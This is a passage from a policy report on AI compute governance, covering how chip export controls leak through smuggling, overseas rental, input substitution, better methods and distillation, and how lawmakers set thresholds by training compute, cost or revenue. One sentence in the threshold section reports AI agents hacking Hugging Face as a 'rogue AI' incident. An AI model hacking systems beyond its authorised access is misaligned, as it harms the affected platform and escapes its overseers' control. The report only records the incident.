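| The same chips from elsewhere | Months for existing chips, years for new factories | About 1.3 to 2 times the normal price if smuggled | Chip tracking, allied controls, penalties for sellers |
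| The same compute rented abroad | Weeks if the data centre exists, one to four years if not | Close to the cost of buying | Duties on data centre operators |
| More of another input | At once if the developer has spare capacity | Up to three times the chips and power in the example below | Scarcity of the other input |
| Better methods | Gradually, over months or years | Researchers and experiments | Nothing completely |
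| Copying from existing models | Weeks or months after a stronger model appears | Very little compared with the original training | Limits on access to the model, unless its developer has released it openly |

Each route needs its own inputs, so the designer should next check whether the developer can get them. The designer should then assume the government has closed the most productive route and repeat the estimate, because the developer will turn to the remaining routes.

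Better methods and copying weaken a rule on any input because they reduce the chips, power and money needed to reach a given capability. The other routes depend on which input the rule limits. Under a power cap, for example, a developer might get power from another source, such as gas turbines on the site.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

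The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each one sold, and got about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%.

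Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the same CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

This route can grow faster than governments close it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but that Nvidia didn't put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

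### Chips rented abroad

Renting chips abroad, which was legal until November 2026, was Chinese companies' largest source of computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
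| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

On these figures, about half of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents came through smuggling or rental. ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million in a companion analysis, by estimating how much computing Chinese models need. It found a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that companies use only 20% of their total capacity. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million, so the match is weak evidence that 2.8 million is right.

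*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range for rentals, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from known deals, while the upper one includes all the compute that cloud companies might have had available to rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end.

Chinese developers can probably use this capacity for large training runs if it is at a large site, although ChinaTalk doubts that latency will let them use much of it. The chips in a run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

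Tan also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. That comes to $80,000 per chip, or about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. A developer might pay about $40,000 to buy and house an H100, so renting doesn't seem to have cost much more than buying, though the comparison depends on the length of the contract.

Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the American rule now restricting such rentals has a threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. The rule has two gaps. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026), so enforcement depends on knowing what the rented chips are used for. It also applies only to overseas data centres. Tan notes that the bureau has few powers over rentals inside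 the United States, because selling chips to a company there isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would cover both.

Closing the route has drawbacks for other countries. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. Tan warns that such countries may turn to Chinese chips, though China has few to export now. American intelligence agencies could also lose information about Chinese developers that they can collect from American cloud companies. A government may therefore prefer to leave the route open if developers would otherwise use one it can't monitor.

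### Replacing one input with another

The *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price, with output held constant. If chips become 10% more expensive relative to research staff, and developers respond by using 5% fewer chips per researcher, σ is 0.5.

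For a quantity limit, it is more useful to ask how much of the second input would make up for losing some of the first. A standard formula gives the answer when the two inputs initially matter equally:

*output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

A and B are the amounts of the two inputs, each starting at 1. The table shows how much more of B the developer needs to keep output the same.

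| σ | If A falls by 20% | If A falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 33% more | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 25% more | 100% more |
| 2 | 22% more | 67% more |

The size of the cut matters as much as the elasticity. At σ = 0.5, a developer can make up for a 20% cut by using a third more of the other input, but no amount of that input can make up for a 50% cut. A test of a mild rule may therefore overstate how much a stricter one would leak.

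For a particular chip, the elasticity of substitution between chips and power is essentially zero. An H100 needs its 1.4 kilowatts, and a developer can't replace the chip with more electricity. Substitution becomes possible when the developer can use slower chips instead.

Suppose a rule takes away 100,000 H100s, which need 140 megawatts, and the developer replaces them with chips that have a third of the speed and the same power draw. It needs 300,000 of them and 420 megawatts to finish the same run in the same time. What it can actually do depends on the power available:

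| Power available | Slower chips it can run | Size of the run compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 140 MW | 100,000 | 33% |
| 280 MW | 200,000 | 67% |
| 420 MW | 300,000 | 100% |

A developer with only the original 140 megawatts can't use this route, even if slower chips are free. It could stretch a 100-day run to 300 days, but besides the delay, the run would still use three times the electricity. A chip rule therefore leaks less when power is also scarce.

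Real chips are usually less wasteful than this. Nvidia's A100 runs at about a third of an H100's speed but draws 400 watts instead of 700. Doing the same work on A100s therefore takes about 1.8 times the electricity, before counting the rest of the server and the building.

China has enough power for this kind of substitution. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, according to City Journal, though much of that is wind and solar and doesn't run all the time. The extra 280 megawatts in the example would be less than a thousandth of the new capacity. China is limited by its supply of slower chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while China legally received about a million Nvidia processors that year. In a later report, Epoch AI expects the gap with Nvidia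 to last through the decade even if Huawei and China's memory makers meet their targets. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to make up for its older manufacturing, but the first chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

### How fast better methods reduce the need for compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. If a regulator cut a developer's computing power to a tenth, better methods could make up for the loss in about two years at the lower rate, or in less than seven months at the higher one.

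The estimates at the two ends of the range measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), used recent models' scores on capability tests to estimate how quickly the smallest training run able to reach a given score shrank.

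Scher's measure picks up improvements that the older one misses. Developers now do much of their work after the initial training, when they teach a model to reason or write code. This can raise test scores without making the model much better at predicting text. Developers also train small models on the output of larger ones. The small model's training compute then looks tiny because it leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Some of the 60-fold rate therefore comes from copying larger models, and a designer who adds the two routes together will count that part twice.

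*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If a rule confines a developer to small runs, that developer would probably improve more slowly than these averages suggest. For planning, the threefold rate seems a reasonable minimum for frontier developers, and a much higher rate is more realistic for those catching up.

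### What DeepSeek's models show

DeepSeek's V3 is the most common example of better methods defeating a chip rule. It used less than a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and matched or beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

This does show that a developer with modest computing power can reach a level that was near the frontier a few months earlier. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* takes DeepSeek as a sign that Chinese developers can adapt to limits on compute. But DeepSeek is poor evidence that the chip controls failed, because it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, and DeepSeek needed less than 2% of that number. We can therefore infer little from the run about what happens when a Chinese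 developer needs 100,000 chips.

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost of about $5.6 million by applying a rental price to the final training run, which took about two months. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it doesn't show that frontier AI has become cheap.

CNAS (2025) argues that efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 have not made compute less important, because the country with more of it can still train stronger systems, serve more users and run more experiments. American developers can use DeepSeek's methods too, with many more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year while the United States kept its lead in chips. That lead is still useful to a government that wants to stay ahead, but efficient models like R1 make it harder to keep a particular capability from spreading.

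It also changes how large a leak a regulator can ignore. Tan describes a Chinese start-up, INF Tech, that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He suggests this was orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That is fair by late-2025 standards, but 2,300 B200s have about 2.6 times the computing speed of the cluster that trained V3.

### Would a cap on compute slow research?

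A limit on compute might also keep developers from getting around it with better training methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), using 36 innovations from the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware, in order to find how many of the 36 would have been possible under a given cap.

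Very strict caps would have blocked only about half, whether they limited total operations to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or hardware to eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a millionth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

A cap on hardware and a cap on operations would block different work. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed many chips to test. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among processors, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations, so only the hardware cap would have stopped it.

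Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers. Researchers also try many ideas that fail, and the ones that succeed may need much larger tests before a company risks an expensive run on them. A cap could slow this testing even if it didn't affect the discoveries themselves. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. The number of operations used in the experiments is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

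The study is good evidence that a chip limit won't stop people from finding better methods, but weaker evidence about how fast they can use those methods at the frontier. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on training and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

Better methods may also make training harder to find. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training spread over many sites could weaken rules that rely on spotting large clusters.

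### Copying from existing models

A developer needs much less compute to build a strong model if it trains the model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with the kind of reinforcement learning it had used for R1, instead of distillation, scored 47%.

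The extra training can take very little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) improved an existing model's reasoning with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. That is about seven chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. But they started with a capable model that Alibaba had already paid to train, so the seven chip-hours cover only the last step.

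Companies can restrict distillation by checking who their customers are and limiting heavy use. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms, which suggests that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody can withdraw the copies. Distillation is still limited, because a developer that relies on it has to wait for someone else to train the stronger model.

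### Measuring leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. If one country taxes carbon, some steelmaking may move to another, and emissions there rise. They define the leakage rate as:

*leakage rate = increase in emissions elsewhere ÷ reduction in emissions where the rule applies*

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined the results of 25 studies and found an average leakage rate of 14% for policies without charges on imports. At that rate, a country that cut its emissions by 100 tonnes would reduce the world's by 86.

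The same calculation for chips requires a guess about what China would have bought without controls. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025, or four million. They legally imported about 460,000, so the controls took away 3.5 million. If they recovered 1.5 million through smuggling and rental, the leakage rate was about 42%. The rate would be 58% if they would have bought only 15% of the world's chips, and 27% if they would have bought 30%. All three rates are probably too high, since Chinese companies would have rented some chips abroad anyway to serve customers there.

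The controls therefore seem to have leaked more than a typical carbon policy, while still keeping a lot of computing power from Chinese companies. But the comparison with carbon fails in an important way, because it matters who ends up with the chips. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a carbon policy with 14% leakage is 86% as useful as it looks. If smugglers spread 660,000 H100-equivalents across hundreds of small buyers, nobody can train a frontier model with them, but one developer with 100,000 can do a large run, even though that is only half a percent of the world's total. Models can also be copied, so a download can undo some of what the controls achieved, which can't happen with emission cuts.

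### When leakage defeats a rule

Leakage shortens the delay that a limit causes. If methods improve at a steady rate, the delay before a restricted developer can train a model as good as the one it had planned is:

*delay in years = ln(compute wanted ÷ compute available) ÷ ln(yearly rate of algorithmic progress)*

The developer at the start of this section wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents and had 40,000. The table shows how long it would be delayed if it recovered different shares of the missing 60,000.

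| Share of the gap recovered | Delay at 3-fold progress a year | Delay at 60-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 2.7 months |
| 25% | 6.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 75% | 1.8 months | 2 weeks |

Whether these delays are worthwhile depends on the government's goal. Six months may be enough to finish safety tests or patch vulnerable software before a capability spreads. If the goal is to keep the capability within a small group permanently, the rule fails in every row, and leakage affects only how soon. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can accept a good deal of leakage, because its own developers will have advanced further by the time the rival gains the capability.

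Conditions on access can remain effective with more leakage than limits on quantity can, because a developer can get the chips it needs by complying. Suppose it needs 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, or $270 million in total. Smuggled chips at 1.3 to 2 times the normal price would cost an extra $81 million to $270 million, and the developer would risk prosecution. If the legal chips require a $5 million safety test, the developer has a strong incentive to take it.

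A designer setting a quantity limit should therefore add up what the developer can get through all the routes. For a condition such as a safety test, the price of the cheapest large route matters most. Before November 2026 that route was renting chips in Southeast Asia, which seems to have cost about as much as buying them. A safety test attached only to exported chips would have done little to constrain a Chinese developer willing to rent, however well customs officers dealt with smuggling.

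## Choosing the threshold: operations, cost or capability

A government can't apply a safety test or a reporting duty to every AI model, because thousands of companies and researchers train small ones that pose no large-scale risk. Lawmakers need a threshold, a measured value above which these requirements apply. Most have chosen training compute, and some have added the cost of the training run or the developer's revenue. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring the model's capabilities instead.

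### What a threshold has to do

Heim and Koessler judge a measure by whether it tracks risk, is hard to get around and spares small firms, and by whether developers can know it before training and outsiders can check it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, includes a similar list. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's technology department should aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and others can verify.

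A threshold should also cover the same kinds of training run whichever input is scarce, because the scarce input changes over time. If a rule covers a run when chips are scarce but not when money is, its scope changes without anyone deciding to change it.

No measure does well on all six tests. The ratings below are a rough judgement.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Hard to game | Spares small firms | Steady when the binding input changes |
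|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well | Yes | Roughly | Fairly | Less each year | Yes |
| Cost of a training run | Fairly well | Roughly | With access to accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's revenue | Poorly | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Mostly |
| Developer's spending on AI | Fairly well | Yes | With access to accounts | Fairly | Yes | Partly |
| Measured capability | Best | No | With access to the model | No | Not if everyone must test | Yes |
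| Chips or megawatts at a site | Poorly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to start from the outcome they want. Lawmakers can use a crude measure if developers only have to register, but they need a better one if the rule could stop a company from releasing a model.

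### What the laws and bills measure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

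American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, originally used only that threshold. Critics warned that falling costs would bring many ordinary models above it, so an amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025).

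SB 53 replaced the test based on the cost of the training run with one based on the company's revenue. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. A developer that meets only the compute test has to publish a short transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million to spare start-ups.

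New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 used training cost in its threshold and also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought it close to California's law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed two versions in Congress. Their Great American AI Act would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte's office published the discussion draft on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Their second bill, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), drops that exemption for the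 basic duties and adds two higher tiers based on revenue and spending. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Status | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
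| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $50 million for any duties |
| FRONTIER Act, basic tier | In committee | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | In committee | As above | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
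| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | In committee | As above | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains what each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Large ones would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest would have to give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

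Another federal bill from July 2026 uses cost alone as its threshold. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model that cost $100 million or more to train, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

A law that covers the right developers may still not cover the right events. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is probably because state laws define a reportable incident partly by actual harm, such as an injury, so a different compute threshold would not have helped.

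### Why counting operations works under any shortage

A shortage of chips, power or capital can change how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run, but a given number of operations is the same amount of computation however the developer reaches it.

The table shows three ways to do 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, with 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Method | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
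| H100s for 100 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| H100s for 300 days | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| Chips a third as fast, with the same power draw, for 100 days | 87,000 | 122 MW |

A developer short of power might choose the 300-day run, while one that can't buy fast chips might use the slower ones. A rule for sites with more than 20,000 chips would miss the 300-day run. The 50-megawatt threshold in NERC's draft grid standards would catch only the run on slower chips, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would treat all three runs the same.

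The American laws and bills count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid them by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. They also count 16-bit and 8-bit operations equally, so using less precise arithmetic makes a run faster and cheaper but doesn't reduce the count.

Chip counts and megawatts are still useful for deciding which sites must report, but they are poor tests of whether a particular model needs oversight.

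### Why a cost line moves with the market

SB 1047 would have based the cost of training on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. That price depends on which input is scarce. Customers bid it up when chips are short, but it may fall when capital is short because fewer customers can pay.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. At 40% utilisation, it needs about 83 million chip-hours.

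| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Covered by SB 1047's double test? |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $250 million | Yes |
| $2 | $167 million | Yes |
| $1 | $83 million | No |

The run and the model are identical in every row. SB 1047 would have applied only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so a fall in chip rents would have exempted this developer. A shortage of capital could lower rents and so weaken the rule just as more chips became available to anyone who still had money.

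Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either would trigger the duties. Developers can trade cost for compute to some extent, since machine-generated training data takes a lot of compute but may cost little, while data written by people costs money and takes almost no compute. A developer that games one threshold may therefore still cross the other. With both thresholds in place, the run in the example would remain covered at every price.

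### How the lines age

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability at least threefold a year. After three years, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take:

*10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP*

A developer could then match the first model that crossed a 10²⁵ line with a 27th of its compute, and the line wouldn't apply.

A threshold set in dollars becomes outdated because methods improve and chips get cheaper. At $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million H100-hours, or about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the same budget buys 2.2 times as much after three years.

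| Years | Compute for a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys | What that compute is worth with year-0 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁸ |

Measured by what a developer can achieve just below it, the compute line loosens about threefold a year and the dollar line 3.9-fold.

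For small firms, the effect is the opposite. A developer always has to spend $100 million to cross the cost threshold, apart from inflation, but the cost of training with 10²⁶ FLOP falls from about $140 million in the first year of the example to $63 million three years later. A fixed compute threshold therefore reaches poorer developers over time, even as it misses more models that would once have needed enough compute to cross it.

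This is why Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower a compute threshold, and falling costs or evidence that models just above it are harmless as reasons to raise it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt small firms but couldn't respond to a dangerous capability that had become cheap to train.

### What training compute leaves out

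A model can become more capable after its main training run. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers, and its answers improve when it has more compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly took much less than 10²⁶ operations to train. They argue that compute used after training may now contribute as much to a model's capability as training compute does.

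Other improvements after the main run have similar effects. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise performance as much as using five to 20 times more training compute. If so, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover it.

Distillation creates another gap, because the count for the smaller model leaves out the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 also omitted the development of its R1 model, although V3 was trained on R1's data. Counting the teacher model would close this gap for a developer that distils its own models. It would work less well when another company owns the teacher, because the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train it.

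Even for a single model, people disagree about which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, the main run, in which the model learns to predict text. It uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 10²⁵ to generate synthetic training data, and 2 × 10²⁵ on failed runs.

| What counts | Total | Who counts this way |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10²⁵ | Heim and Koessler |
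| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | FRONTIER Act |
| Synthetic data as well | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | A recital of the EU AI Act |
| Failed runs as well | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Casper and colleagues |

With a line at 10²⁶, the first two methods leave the developer out and the other two include it.

Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone because later training usually used about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. That argument had weakened by mid-2025, when industry observers told Ball and Ramakrishnan that later training took 10 to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to rise. Still, the largest total in the example is only 1.6 times the smallest, which equals about four months of growth when training compute grows fourfold a year.

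Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two harder cases. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all its compute might count as training. And if an AI system above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, a new model using that design might need too little compute to be covered. A legislature would have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's status.

The rules Casper and colleagues propose would settle many of the simpler cases. Developers would count everything they spend on a project, make reasonable estimates where records are missing, and give regulators an itemised report. They could leave out models and data that others had released openly, as well as work done only to reduce risks to society. A developer's own releases from the previous six months would still count, so it couldn't claim the exemption by releasing a half-finished model and downloading it again.

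The exemption for safety work would be hard to police, because companies could label ordinary improvements as safety research. But without an exemption, a spending test can discourage safety work. The FRONTIER Act's test includes money for security and evaluation, so a developer spending just over $1 billion could drop out of the large tier by cutting its safety budget.

Under SB 53's definition, given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's giant model is therefore not covered. But two companies could each do 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model and both claim to be below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer.

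### Whether to use compute at all

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be out of date. Dean Ball made an economic argument against compute thresholds the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American law regulates banks partly by size, which works reasonably well because banks want to grow. But AI developers already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

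Ball objected to such a rule whether officials keep raising the threshold or leave it fixed. A rising threshold covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, and misses smaller developers that soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. A fixed threshold eventually covers much of the industry.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a rough guide to risk. They would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what the developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would hurt start-ups most. Testing costs money, and most small models would be harmless.

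Hooker and Ball are right that a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide each year. Their objections are much stronger against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe than against one that uses the threshold to choose which models to test first. A first filter is mainly meant to avoid thousands of pointless tests, so it can miss some models and still be useful, provided that officials have another way to reach those models.

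### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to large AI developers, whatever models they train. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They think only five to ten American companies would qualify as frontier developers.

This avoids many of the accounting problems. A regulator wouldn't need to know how a developer divided its compute between pre-training, synthetic data and failed experiments. The rules could also cover activities that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. A model a developer uses internally would fall under the same rules as one it sells.

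The proposal works less well for risks from small developers. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company that only distils other people's models might use even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want to rely only on company-based rules, but a government that did would have to wait for such a developer to grow before regulating it.

Revenue is an easy financial measure to check, but a company can train a frontier model before it sells much. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, when its revenue was reportedly about $28 million. That would have been far below SB 53's $500 million threshold and too little for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. That tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would owe only the basic duties. Changing the test to require either revenue or spending would fix this.

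Spending is a better guide to what a developer can build, but it changes with prices. At the rents in the earlier example, a company that uses 100 million H100-hours a year spends $300 million when chips are scarce and $100 million when they are plentiful. Counting all the operations a company uses in a year would avoid that problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention yearly compute as a possible trigger, but the laws and bills in the table all measure the company by revenue or spending.

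Lawmakers still have to decide which companies to cover. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists this among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice, and expects those choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### The quarrel over 10²⁵

In October 2026, a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading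 models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

The arithmetic supports part of his case. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for 10²⁷. If computing gets 30% cheaper per year in the sense used above, the smaller run would cost less than $4 million after five years, which many start-ups could afford.

Forecasts also suggest that the number of covered models will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much computing the world would use for AI and divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

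| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

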